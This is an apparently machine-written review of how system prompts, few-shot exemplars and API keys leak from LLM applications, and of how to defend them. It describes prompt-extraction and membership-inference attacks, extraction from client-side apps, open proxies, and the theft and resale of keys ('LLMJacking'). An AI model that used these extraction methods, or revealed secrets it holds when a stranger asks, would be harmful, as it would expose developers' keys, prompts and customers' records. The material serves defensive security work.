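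Prompts are harder to extract from applications that show users less of the model's output. Li and colleagues found that an existing attack recovered less when software removed everything but the final answer, and less from long, structured prompts than from short ones. Their own method, which reconstructs a prompt section by section, recovers some of what the existing attack missed.

Unlike most applications, the ticket sorter can have its server reject any answer other than "billing", "technical" or "urgent". Each reply then carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information. A single reply can't reveal the system message, and a limit on tickets per customer would make it slow to piece together from many replies.

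### Defences and their cost in usefulness

Most applications have to return free text, so they need some other defence. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called LeakBench to compare seven of them. It contains 50 system prompts based on real ones, 200 extraction queries for each of three open models, and about 5,000 ordinary queries to check that the application still works. Another model scored both leakage and the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. The results on Llama-3.1-8B include two further rows, for a plain secrecy instruction and for the researchers' own defence, AREA:

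| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain secrecy instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Four ways of adding defensive text to the prompt | 5.63 to 7.09 | 7.13 to 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper (checks answers for leaks) | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation (replaces the prompt with learned vectors) | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec (replaces the prompt with learned vectors) | 1.11 | 4.36 |
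| AREA (adds learned vectors to the prompt) | 1.40 | 7.13 |

Defensive text hardly affects ordinary answers, but does little to stop leaks. PromptKeeper did better on the other two models, with leakage of about 2.5, but answer quality fell to around 4. PromptKeeper relies on ordinary answers being statistically similar, and in open-ended applications they vary so much that it misclassifies many of them as leaks.

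PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the text with a soft prompt or similar vectors, which are numbers that influence the model directly and don't correspond to words. The model then has no text to repeat, but the vectors come from a limited set of sample questions and answers, so they can miss rules that the samples didn't cover.

A product sold to stop prompt injection may not help prevent prompt leaks. DataSentinel, an injection detector, caught only 38.3% of LeakBench's extraction queries, probably because many of them don't try to take over the task.

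To find out why secrecy instructions fail, Yang and colleagues measured the model's attention to the instruction and to the attacker's query as it began its answer. When an attack succeeded, attention had usually shifted towards the query, which they call attention drift. They traced the shift through the attention calculation, where a function called softmax converts each earlier token's score into an attention weight. The attacker's tokens scored slightly higher on average because they were closer to what the model was about to write. Softmax magnifies such differences, so a token that scores 2 points more than another gets *e*² (about 7.4) times the weight.

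On Llama-3.1-8B, the published averages for scores that weren't negative were 0.73 for the attacker's tokens and 0.63 for the instruction's, a gap that would add only about 10% to a token's weight. A few tokens with very high scores presumably account for most of the drift. The measurements show that drift and leaks occur together, but not that drift causes leaks. Attention might move to the query because the model is already going to comply.

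AREA adds a soft prompt after the secrecy instruction and trains it to draw the model's attention back to that instruction. The training also rewards a fixed refusal to extraction queries and penalises changes to ordinary answers, so the shift in attention may not have caused the good results. AREA held up well against attackers who knew how it worked. In a deliberately pessimistic test, the researchers chose the best attacks by comparing the output with the true prompt. The similarity score rose to about 0.67 after 90 rounds, mostly because the output paraphrased the prompt.

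An app developer can't use AREA on a rented model. The training needs the model's weights, and the soft prompt has to go in as vectors, which a text API doesn't accept. Yang and colleagues designed AREA for platform operators, who have the weights and can input vectors directly. AREA takes about nine minutes on one high-end graphics card for each system prompt. In a trial on three agents, they converted the soft prompt to text, which a hosted API could accept, but someone would still have to train the soft prompt on an open model first.

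### Secrets that affect ordinary answers

Even a model that refuses every request for a secret can leak it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. None revealed it in 160 direct attempts. The researchers then made harmless, unrelated requests and trained a small model to guess the secret from the answers. It recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit secrets 82% of the time from Opus. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing useful when the secret had four or more digits.

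The leak probably occurs because a model told to keep a number secret avoids writing it. One answer reveals little, but over many answers the missing value becomes noticeable. A longer secrecy policy made the leak worse. With a one-line instruction, the attack guessed 5.4% of Opus's digits correctly, no better than chance. With a wordy policy, it guessed 64.3% correctly.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer defences worked better against direct extraction. Developers can avoid this choice by leaving secret values out of the prompt. The attack by Fairoze and colleagues works only if the instructions single out a specific value for protection and the attacker knows its length. It poses a real threat to a PIN or a customer's account number, but little threat to a rule about legal action.

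### Customer records used as exemplars

Exemplars leak in the same ways as instructions, but the leak may harm someone other than the developer. If the developer copied the exemplars from real tickets, extracting them could reveal a customer's name and complaint word for word. *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs* (Flemings, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that models will repeat private exemplars in their output.

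An attacker may also try to learn just whether a particular record is in the prompt, which is called membership inference. This can do harm by itself. If a clinic's assistant uses exemplars from patients with a certain disease, finding that someone's record is among them reveals their diagnosis.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, showed that an attacker can do this using only the model's answers. One of their methods works even when the application can return only fixed labels. It measures how hard it is to make the model mislabel the record, which is harder when the prompt already contains the record with its right label. On a scale where 0 means guessing, this method scored over 95% against LLaMA on two datasets and over 60% against GPT-3.5 on another. Restricting the ticket sorter to three words therefore protects its instructions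 better than it would protect real tickets used as exemplars.

Choosing exemplars by their similarity to the input increases the risk. If an application picked 3 exemplars at random from 10,000 records, any given record would appear in about 0.03% of prompts. With similarity-based retrieval, an attacker who submits a version of someone's record will probably bring that record into the prompt. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) tested this with attackers who had only a paraphrase. The attackers asked questions about incomplete versions of a text and checked whether the model still answered correctly, which it could do by using the exemplar.

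With news articles and a small Gemma model, the attack identified 26.5% of the records in the collection while wrongly flagging 1% of the records outside it as members. It was weaker on a larger Gemma model, and the study tested only small, older models with one exemplar per prompt, so the rates may be quite different for a current service.

Neither secrecy instructions nor an output filter solves the problem. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) planted a distinctive record among the exemplars half of the time and tried to tell from the output whether it was there. An ordinary injection failed when GPT-5 checked each answer for private information, but a query designed around the planted record still succeeded every time, because the answer was only a label and gave the filter nothing private to detect. This is a worst-case test, in which the attacker knows exactly what to look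 for.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on such attacks. It adds enough randomness that the output hardly depends on any one record. For any two collections *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs, a differentially private method *M* must satisfy

P[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> · P[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of absent records can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of the records present, because the limit is roughly *e*² times the 1% error rate. By the same formula, a service that lets an attacker identify 26.5% at that error rate must have an ε of at least about 3.3.

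One way to achieve this is to split the exemplars among several prompts, then add noise to the combined answers. Choi and colleagues found that two such methods reduced accuracy considerably, and that some of the loss remained without the noise because each prompt contained only part of the data. The privacy protection also weakens as the application answers more queries. Retrieving exemplars weakens it further, since the usual guarantees rely on choosing them at random.

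Kulkarni and colleagues tested splitting without noise. In most cases it cut their attack's success by up to a factor of five, but it gave no formal guarantee and needed several model calls for each answer. Flemings and colleagues got much better results by using the randomness already present in how a model picks its words. At ε = 2, the quality score for summaries of conversations fell by only 0.3%. This method needs control over how the model picks each token, which hosted services don't normally give.

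If the exemplars are fixed, the developer can generate synthetic versions from the real records once, with differential privacy, and reuse them for any number of tickets without further loss of privacy. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (2023) describes a method for this. For every new token, the method draws a random sample of private records, splits it into groups and has the model predict the next token from each group. It then combines the predictions with added noise and picks one token, so no single record can affect the text much.

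Privacy loss grows with each token generated, but *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, notes that about 12 synthetic examples are enough for few-shot use. More examples may not help. In *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), the best score on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, was 81.4 with eight synthetic exemplars and 75.5 with twelve, both without privacy protection.

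For a simple task like sorting tickets, staff can write the exemplars by hand. Removing names from real tickets is quicker but less safe, because the remaining details may still identify the customer. For example, a ticket about forty people locked out of a particular program could point to a single company. Differentially private generation makes more sense when realistic exemplars are hard to invent, as with medical notes.

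### Whether a prompt is worth protecting

In effect, OWASP advises developers to write every prompt as if strangers will read it, leaving out passwords, keys, database names, user roles and the structure of permissions. It recommends a separate check on the model's output over an instruction not to reveal something, and permission checks outside the model, where a leaked prompt can't weaken them.

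Wei and colleagues see the prompt as the main asset of an application built on a rented model, since anyone who has the prompt can copy the application at almost no cost. They found 119 nearly identical pairs of custom GPTs. In two of the pairs, different builders used exactly the same instructions, which suggests copying, though a shared template could also explain it. Yang and colleagues also call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property, but acknowledge that their leakage scores don't measure how much a leaked prompt helps someone clone an application.

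A leaked prompt can also help with other attacks, so even a developer whose prompt has no commercial value has some reason to keep it private. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who reads a system prompt's prohibitions and then designs an injection to get around them. Li and colleagues measured this effect by comparing how often later attacks succeeded with and without an extracted prompt. On agents, the prompts recovered by their method scored 30.5% better on this measure than those recovered by earlier methods.

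At least one large company, xAI, publishes its system prompt for Grok, so Zheng and colleagues could check their extraction against the original. The match was close, at 0.89. xAI gives away little by publishing, because its rivals still don't have the model, but a start-up that rents the same model as its competitors may have few advantages besides its prompt.

Such a company might also hope for legal protection. Trade-secret law generally requires owners to take reasonable steps to keep information secret, so a secrecy instruction could have some legal value even if it rarely stops extraction. Publishing the prompt would give up that protection.

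Both positions rule out putting API keys or customers' records in a prompt, but they differ on business logic. In OWASP's view, a developer can leave it there as long as nothing depends on keeping it secret. A developer who considers the logic valuable has more reason to move it, for example by calculating prices in server code and giving the model only the result. Any wording left in the prompt will probably leak if someone tries hard to extract it.

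## What browser and mobile apps reveal about prompts and keys

If an app builds its requests on the customer's device, the customer can read the prompt and the key directly, without having to extract the prompt through the model as every attack in the last section did.

### What the owner of a device can read

A browser has to download a program before it can run it. Websites usually deliver their code as a bundle, which is one or more JavaScript files that a build tool assembles from the developer's source code. The tool also minifies the code, removing spaces and comments and shortening variable names so that the page loads faster. Minified code is tedious to read, but the prompt stays in plain English because the model has to receive the developer's exact words. In the ticket sorter's bundle, the sentence about outages and threats of legal action would stand out among the one-letter names.

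A source map undoes most of the minification. This file links each piece of minified code to the line it came from, so that programmers can trace errors on a running site, and it often contains the complete original source. If the build settings accidentally publish it, strangers can read the file names and comments, perhaps including one on why the company treats a threat to sue as urgent. The same can happen when a company distributes a program as an installable package.

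Environment variables lead to a less obvious mistake. They keep the API key out of the code on a server, but a visitor's browser can't look up the developer's settings, so a build tool for client-side code copies the value into the bundle. The source code might contain this line:

`const key = process.env.MODEL_API_KEY`

The published file would then contain something like this:

`const a = "the key itself"`

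A scan of the repository would find nothing wrong, yet every visitor would receive the key. Some build tools guard against this by copying into the browser code only variables whose names start with a special prefix. A developer who adds that prefix to the key's name to get the app working would still expose the key.

Mobile apps are only somewhat harder to read. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, free tools can decompile an Android app into roughly readable code. Apple encrypts the apps in its App Store, and the iPhone decrypts each one as it loads, so inspecting the code requires a phone with some of Apple's restrictions removed. A developer can also encrypt the key inside the app, but the app then has to include whatever decrypts it.

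Even a well-hidden prompt has to leave the phone when the app sends it. Encryption stops outsiders, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, from reading the request, but the customer controls the phone and can read it there. The app can refuse to work when it suspects that its traffic is being inspected, but that check also runs on the phone, so the customer may be able to disable it.

Deleting a prompt or key from the next version of an app doesn't remove it from copies that people already have. A company can revoke a published key but not a published prompt. That matters most for exemplars copied from real customers' tickets.

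### Keys, open proxies and tokens in iPhone apps

In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on iPhones. The team, mostly at Wake Forest University, searched the US App Store in October 2025 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI writer" and found 5,619 different apps. Student testers tried a sample of 1,092 and could use a language-model feature in 444 of them.

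The researchers used that feature on their own phones and recorded the requests. In 421 apps, the traffic suggested a leak. They then resent each request with a harmless message in place of the original and counted the app as exploitable if the model answered. This worked for 282 apps. The other 139 had servers that no longer ran, credentials that no longer worked, or restrictions that blocked the test.

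The 282 apps are 64% of those with working model features and 26% of the whole sample. They fall into three groups:

| How the app reached the model | Apps | What a copied request gives an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with the provider's API key in the request | 54 | Use of the developer's account with any prompt, until someone revokes the key |
| Through the developer's server, which asked for no credential | 92 | Whatever the server will forward, without needing a credential |
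| Through the developer's server, with a token | 136 | Whatever the server will forward, for as long as it accepts the token |

Of the 54 keys, 42 were for OpenAI. In 28 of the 54 apps (52%, although the paper's introduction gives 47%), the same request also contained the system message. The providers' APIs require the key and the messages in the same request, so an app that calls a provider directly sends its key along with any system message. The other 26 apps may not have used a system message. One request in the paper, from an app calling GPT-5, has only a user message.

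Prompts can also be exposed when the key is hidden. The 92 apps with open servers kept the key off the phone by using a backend proxy, as providers recommend, but the proxies accepted requests from anyone who knew their addresses. In one chat app, the phone's request named the model, limited the answer's length and included the system message, and the server forwarded all of it at the developer's expense. An outsider could read that prompt or replace it. Gao and colleagues report the number of system messages they saw for only the 54 apps with keys, so their figure of 28 does not cover all the exposed prompts.

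The 136 apps with tokens may include some that are carefully built. These apps obtain a token, often a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a signed piece of text that normally names the user and an expiry time. The proxy accepts requests from whoever holds the token, so a copied token that still works an hour later may be working as the developer intended. The researchers sent only one request per credential, to avoid doing harm, so they couldn't tell whether the server limits how much each user may spend. Gao and colleagues class these apps as having "limited" exploitability.

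Excluding the tokens gives a firmer figure of 146 apps, or 33% of the 444. *Your Key is Mine*, the same team's pilot study by Gao, Wang and Zhang, counted only embedded keys and open servers and found them in 52 of 203 apps, or 26%.

Most of the 282 apps were obscure, with a median of 16 user ratings. But 15% had more than 1,000 ratings, and the most popular had over 2.3 million. None of the finance and medical apps leaked, perhaps because of stricter regulation, though there were only 15 of them.

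### What happened after the warnings

The researchers told all 282 developers about the problem through the App Store's contact channel. Ninety days later they sent the original requests again:

| Result after 90 days | Keys and open servers | Tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server refused the request | 27 | 51 | 78 |
| The model still answered | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| The server was unreachable | 47 | 36 | 83 |
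| The server returned another error | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| The account had reached a usage limit | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The paper's abstract says that 72% of the apps remained exploitable, but that figure counts every app except the 78 that refused the request. The researchers confirmed that 66 apps, or 23%, were still exploitable. The 72% also includes apps whose servers were unreachable. Some of these had been withdrawn from the store, which protects the developer's account at least as well as fixing the app would.

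The paper counts the 78 refusals as fixes, which probably overstates how many developers repaired their apps. In 51 of those apps, the server refused a token that had expired since the first test. A server that had always enforced expiry dates would have done the same without any change by the developer, and a fresh token from the same app might still have worked. Only 27 apps show clear evidence of a repair. Fifteen developers revoked their keys, and twelve added authentication to an open server.

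Revoking a key takes a few minutes, but the app also needs a new way to reach the model. Closing an open proxy means changing both the server and the app, and customers who don't update may lose the feature. This may be why open proxies made up 31 of the 36 apps in the "still answered" row of the first column.

The 30 tokens that still worked show that an app can use authentication and still have little protection. Thirteen were fixed strings with no expiry, and five were JWTs whose developers had left out the expiry time. Six had lifetimes of 100 days or more, including one from an app with over 100,000 ratings that was valid until 2125. Five had expired, but the server still accepted them. For one of these, the developer had set a sensible lifetime of one hour, but the server accepted the token 128 days after it expired. The last was a short-lived token for a user's session.

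Some developers had instead tried to stop people from inspecting the traffic. Gao and colleagues found such protection in 143 of the 444 apps and got past it in 58. They succeeded in 55 of the 100 apps with a single protection but only 3 of the 43 with several, so they recommend combining protections. However, these figures measure resistance to one research tool with limited time for each app, and someone interested in a particular app can spend longer on it. Even when the traffic is hidden, anyone who learns an open proxy's address in another way, such as by taking the app apart, can still use the proxy.

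The 85 protected apps that resisted the tool may have leaks the study couldn't see, so the true share of apps with leaks could be higher. It could also be lower, because the testers left out 318 apps that required payment, an invitation or the user's own API key, and a company with paying users has more reason to check who is calling its server. The results therefore describe free apps in the US store that advertised their AI features in late 2025.

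Gao and colleagues would like Apple to run tests like these before it accepts an app. They also suggest that providers watch for keys used by many different devices. That signal seems promising because a key on a developer's server is normally used from a few machines, while a key inside an app is used from thousands.

Comparable figures for Android are harder to find. According to Gao and colleagues, LM-Scout, a 2025 study of 2,600 Android apps, found hardcoded language model keys and ways around the usage limits in 127 of them. Much larger scans exist for Google's keys, because of a mistake that did not begin with developers.

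### How map keys became Gemini keys

A website that shows a Google map needs an API key so that Google knows which customer to bill. For years, Google told developers to paste this key into the page's HTML, where any visitor can see it. That was reasonable, because the key served mainly as an identifier. Google wrote in its checklist for Firebase, its service for app developers, that such keys "are not secret".

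Google then let keys of the same type authenticate requests to Gemini. In February 2026 Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked credentials, published Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. Leon explains that a key could gain access to Gemini years after its owner had made it public.

Suppose the company with the ticket sorter put a map of its offices on its website in 2023. In 2025 one of its programmers switches on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project to try out the sorter. Google's keys had no restrictions by default, so unless someone has limited the map key to particular services, it now works for Gemini too. Google sent no warning. The programmer may have kept the sorter's own key on a server, but anyone can copy the map key from the website.

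A stranger with that key could run up the company's bill or use up its quota, which would stop the company's sorter from working. The key also gave access to files and cached text that the company had stored through Gemini. A company that had cached its prompt with Gemini might have exposed that prompt through the key in its map.

To see how common this was, Leon searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with access to Gemini. According to PPC Land, that edition covers 2.29 billion pages, so there was about one such key for every 800,000 pages. The owners included banks, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been in the source code of a product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

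PPC Land also reports that Quokka, a mobile security firm, scanned 250,000 mobile apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them, with over 35,000 different keys in total. The 39.5% includes apps with any sort of Google key, and many of those keys may never have worked with Gemini, so it can't be compared directly with Leon's figure.

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after Leon had sent examples from Google's own websites, and soon began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. The underlying problem wasn't fixed until 19 June 2026, when Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini, so a forgotten map key with no restrictions no longer works there.

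Google is also replacing the keys themselves. Its older "standard" keys identify a project for billing but not the caller. The new "authorization" keys belong to a specific service account and work only with Gemini by default, and Google blocks them faster when it detects a leak. All new keys from Google AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, are authorization keys. Gemini was scheduled to stop accepting standard keys, including restricted ones, in September 2026, and Google's documentation still described this as a coming change early that month.

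In *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Truffle Security accepts that these changes address the core of the problem, since enabling Gemini no longer changes what an old map key can do. Publishing a Gemini key is still unsafe, and Google tells developers never to put one in a production web or mobile app.

### What stolen keys cost

In February 2026, a three-person development team in Mexico was charged $82,314 for about two days of Gemini use, when its normal bill was about $180 a month. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that someone had used the team's key to generate images and text, and that Google had not reduced the bill by early March. Truffle Security lists this case with those of a Canadian business owner billed $10,000 and a developer who described a loss of $1 million. All three accounts come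 from the victims. It isn't clear how the Mexican team's key leaked, so the case is better evidence of what a stolen key can cost than of losses caused by the map problem.

The evaluation group METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 one of its researchers ran AI agents on a rented server behind a login page. The researcher had largely left an AI to write the app, and a bug in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

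METR kept its key on a server, not in client-side code, but the server didn't protect the key once the login failed. Nobody can get the ticket sorter's key by questioning its model. However, an agent that can run commands may be able to read a key stored on its own machine, and it will then reveal that key as easily as anything else it has read.

METR took so long to notice partly because its normal work uses a huge number of tokens and produces many error messages. It wasn't paying for the credits, so it never received an unusually large bill, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that key. A small company with the ticket sorter would be much more likely to notice the theft, if somebody checked the account before the end of the month.

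Thieves can sell access to a model even if they have no use for it themselves. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes an underground market in credentials for language models. One group breaks into companies' accounts, and another pools the stolen access and resells it to subscribers. Markovic reports in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) that a service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of its suppliers used a victim's keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which led to a bill of nearly $1 million.

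Google's security subsidiary Mandiant investigated several of these thefts in 2026 and saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, according to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026). The victims were large organisations, and the thieves most often got in with stolen cloud credentials, not with keys from shipped apps. These sums are therefore not a good estimate of what leaving a key in a mobile app would cost. A small developer's account usually has a lower limit, and most of the apps Gao and colleagues found were too obscure to attract much attention.

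Obscurity is weak protection, though, because thieves can automate the search. Markovic describes a group that collected keys from public code repositories and tested each one with a request too small to set off an alarm. The attacker who robbed METR probably found the site by searching lists of newly registered web addresses for AI-related words.

Revoking a stolen key doesn't always stop the spending at once. The security company Aikido found that deleted Google keys of the older type could keep working for up to 23 minutes, while the newer Gemini keys stopped after about one minute, according to PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes research shows*. Jet Night's supplier was spending about $2,000 a minute, and at that rate a 23-minute delay would cost a further $48,000.

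## Keeping prompts and keys on a server

A server can keep the prompt and the key off the customer's phone. But the developer pays for every request the server forwards to the model, so the server has to check the sender and content of each request.

### One ticket through a backend proxy

Suppose the customer with the old address submits the ticket from a phone, and the company runs a well-designed backend proxy. The phone sends a login token, evidence that the app is genuine, and the text of the ticket. The server then takes eight steps:

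| Step | What the server does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate the user | Checks the login token to find out which customer sent the ticket | Anyone who learns the server's address can use the model |
| 2. Check attestation | Checks that the request comes from the genuine app | A customer can send requests from a script or resell access |
| 3. Enforce quotas | Counts the customer's recent tickets and refuses any over the limit | One account can run up a huge bill |
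| 4. Validate variables | Limits the ticket's length and looks up the customer's plan itself | A customer can send a book-length ticket or claim a better plan |
| 5. Add the system message and exemplars | Puts messages 1 to 7 in front of the ticket | The customer's phone has to supply them, and the customer can rewrite them |
| 6. Attach the key | Loads the key and puts it in the request header | The key has to be on the phone |
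| 7. Call the model | Chooses the model and the maximum length of the answer | A customer can choose the most expensive model and the longest answers |
| 8. Return only the answer | Checks that the answer is one of the three queues, files the ticket and sends back one word | The response may show the customer the prompt or the model's reasoning |

Firebase's *Securing a retail AI endpoint from abuse for virtual try on* (2025) includes sample code for most of these steps. Its example is a shop whose customers can generate pictures of themselves wearing the shop's clothes.

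Attestation is evidence from the device or platform that a request comes from the genuine, unmodified app. Firebase's version, App Check, uses Apple's and Google's checks on phones and reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detection service, in browsers. The app attaches the result to its request as a token. By default, the app can reuse a token until it expires, so a customer could copy one into a script. The shop's server therefore accepts each token only once. Firebase warns that getting a new token for every request adds some delay and sometimes a cost.

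Attestation doesn't show what the user intends. A customer who types an injection into the genuine app passes the check. Someone who automates taps on a real phone may also pass, since the app gets a new token for every request.

The shop allows each user five pictures an hour, or 120 a day. Someone with 1,000 accounts could still generate 120,000 pictures a day, so the company also needs to limit total spending and make it harder to open many accounts. Firebase suggests accepting only users with a verified email address.

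The sample code for the quota counts a user's recent requests in one database operation and records the new request in another, so several requests that arrive together can all pass the quota check before the server records any of them. A single operation that does both would prevent this. The code also prints each request's headers, including the login token, to the server's log, and a developer should remove that line before release.

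Validation is easier for the shop than for the ticket sorter, which has to accept free text. The shop's app sends only a product number, and the server finds the customer's photo, the picture of the product and the prompt.

Some of the proxies in the iPhone study by Gao and colleagues attach the key to whatever messages arrive. This protects the key but not the budget, because strangers can still send their own requests through the proxy. Requiring a login reduces the number of people who can do this, but a customer could still replace message 1 and use the sorter as a free general-purpose assistant. A quota on the number of requests also gives limited protection, because it doesn't limit their size. If sorting a ticket takes 500 tokens and the proxy accepts requests of up to 500,000 tokens, five requests can cost about as much as sorting 5,000 tickets.

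### Server prompt templates

Firebase AI Logic is a ready-made proxy for apps that use Google's Gemini models. Google runs it, keeps the Gemini key on its own servers and can check attestation there, so the developer doesn't need a server. At first, the app still had to send the whole prompt. In December 2025 Firebase added server prompt templates, which are prompts that it stores and fills in on its servers. For the ticket sorter, the phone would send only this:

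```
template: ticket-sorter-v1-0-0
ticket: Your last invoice still shows our old address. Please send a corrected one.
```

Firebase's server finds the template, checks the ticket against the template's rules and inserts it in the prompt. It then sends Gemini the full request, including the system message and exemplars, and returns the response to the phone. In a similar example from Firebase, the app sends only a template ID and the name Jane. The server turns these into a request that names the model, tells it how to format invoices and asks for an invoice for Jane. The company can edit a template without releasing a new version of its app.

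A stored template doesn't stop a modified app from sending its own prompt through the same proxy. To block such requests, the developer has to turn on template-only mode, which rejects any request without a template and returns a 403 (forbidden) error. Firebase's *Enforce template-only mode* explains that the setting applies to every app in the project, so older versions that still send their own prompts lose their AI features. The setting doesn't affect requests that reach Gemini by another route, so someone with a leaked Gemini key can still send any prompt.

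Templates keep the developer's text off the phone and stop customers from rewriting it, but the variables are still untrusted. An injection in the ticket still reaches the model, and a customer can still try to get the model to reveal the prompt in its answers.

Strict rules for template variables reduce the risk of prompt injection. Firebase's *Secure your prompts and iterate faster with server prompt templates* shows a template for a storytelling app. The topic must be 2 to 40 characters and the story 1 to 200 words, and the server checks both values before it composes the prompt. Forty characters leave little room for an injection, but the template also has a variable for the story's language, which accepts any text of any length, so an attacker could put the injection there.

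Firebase also recommends checking the variables in the app. This catches honest mistakes, but a customer who controls the phone can bypass it, so security has to depend on the server's check.

In April 2026 Firebase (2026) announced that templates could also handle chat and function calling, in which the model can call functions in the app. The system message and function definitions stay on the server, but the phone supplies the conversation history, so a customer can alter earlier turns. The phone also runs the function and returns the result. In one of Firebase's examples the function takes a photo, and a modified app could send back a different picture.

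Templates work best when the model's answer matters only to the user. The ticket sorter's answer decides whether an engineer gets a call at night, and Firebase AI Logic would send that answer to the customer's phone. If the phone then filed the ticket, the customer could ignore the answer and choose the urgent queue. According to Firebase, templates also can't query a database, which the sorter must do to look up the customer's plan, and can't yet restrict the answer to a fixed list. The company needs its own server to file tickets safely, and that server might as well call the model too.

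### Short-lived tokens for direct connections

A proxy is less suitable for live speech, because sending audio through another server adds delay. The developer's server can instead give the phone a temporary token, which the phone uses to connect directly to the provider. The server still has to authenticate the customer before issuing the token, and Google's *Ephemeral tokens* warns that the tokens are only as secure as that authentication.

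OpenAI offers such tokens for its Realtime API, where it calls them client secrets, and Google offers them for its Live API. *Dynaseal* (Zhao, Nan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme for calls to language models in general. The developer's server writes the permitted model and the maximum number of tokens into a JWT and signs it with a secret key from the provider, so a customer who changes these limits invalidates the signature. The phone sends the JWT with its request. The provider checks the signature, enforces the limits, sends the model's answer to the phone and then reports it to the developer's server.

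| | OpenAI client secret | Google ephemeral token | Dynaseal token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start a session or call | 10 minutes by default, adjustable from 10 seconds to 2 hours | 1 minute by default | About 1 second |
| Number of uses | Any number of sessions before it expires | One session by default | No limit described |
| Time limit once a session has started | Can continue after the secret expires | 30 minutes by default to send messages | Does not apply |
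| Settings the customer can't change | None of those attached to the secret | Model and configuration, if the developer locks them | Model and maximum number of tokens |

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful, and a limit on uses prevents replay, the reuse of a captured token. If a thief could start ten sessions a second, an OpenAI secret with the default lifetime would allow up to 6,000 sessions, unless another limit applied first. A Dynaseal token would allow about ten calls, and a Google token one session.

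Zhao and colleagues rely on the short lifetime to prevent replay, but a one-second limit could also block honest customers with slow connections. The provider could instead accept each token only once. It would need to store used tokens only until they expired, so the list would take little space even with a somewhat longer lifetime.

The prompt needs separate protection because the phone normally sends the session's settings, including the system message. OpenAI lets the developer attach settings to the client secret, but OpenAI's *Create client secret* notes that the client can override them. The secret therefore keeps the main key off the phone but doesn't stop a customer from replacing the instructions.

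Google lets developers lock settings into the token. MemberJunction, a software platform, locks the system message and the tools this way, so Google's API ignores any attempt by the browser to change them. But MemberJunction also sends them to the browser, because Google's software library expects them there. A customer can therefore read the prompt but can't change it.

Dynaseal limits the cost of each call, but its description doesn't mention fixing the messages. The scheme's main advantage over a proxy is lower traffic, since a proxy has to receive and resend every request and answer. In a workshop version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues report that the scheme reduced the developer's server traffic by up to 99%. That could matter for audio or long documents, but would matter little for an app that sends short tickets and gets one word back. Providers would also have to adopt the scheme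 before developers could use it.

### Where to keep prompts on the server

System messages and few-shot exemplars are safe to keep in application code if the code runs only on the developer's server and the prompts contain no credentials or customer records. Customers can still inject instructions through the ticket, but storing the prompt somewhere else wouldn't prevent that.

The developer can also keep prompts in a configuration store, such as a database that the server reads while it runs, or with a hosted prompt service like Firebase's templates. The choice affects the company's own staff more than its customers:

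| | Source file | Configuration store | Hosted prompt service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompt | Everyone with a copy of the repository | Staff and programs with access to the store | The service and project members with permission |
| Who can change it | Programmers who can change the code | Anyone who can edit the record | Project members with permission, who need not be programmers |
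| Review | Colleagues can review the prompt with the code that uses it | The company has to set up its own process | Depends on the service and the team |
| Versions and rollback | Full history, but going back usually needs a new deployment | Quick to change, but the store may not keep old versions | Quick to change, usually with numbered versions |

OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends keeping prompts in source files. It tells developers to review a prompt in the same pull request (a proposed change that colleagues check) as the product behaviour it supports, and to use feature flags, which are settings that switch between versions without a new deployment. These flags make rollback about as quick as with the other options.

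OpenAI suggests keeping prompts together in a small module, where a function builds each one from typed arguments. The types make it clear which values go into the prompt, but they don't make those values safe, because a customer's name can pass a type check for text and still contain an injection.

A configuration store can unintentionally give people control over a prompt. In Firebase's shop app, the prompt for each product is a field in the product's database record. Anyone who can edit the whole record, perhaps including staff who only update the catalogue, can also change what the model does. If the app fetches the prompt from the configuration store, customers can read it too.

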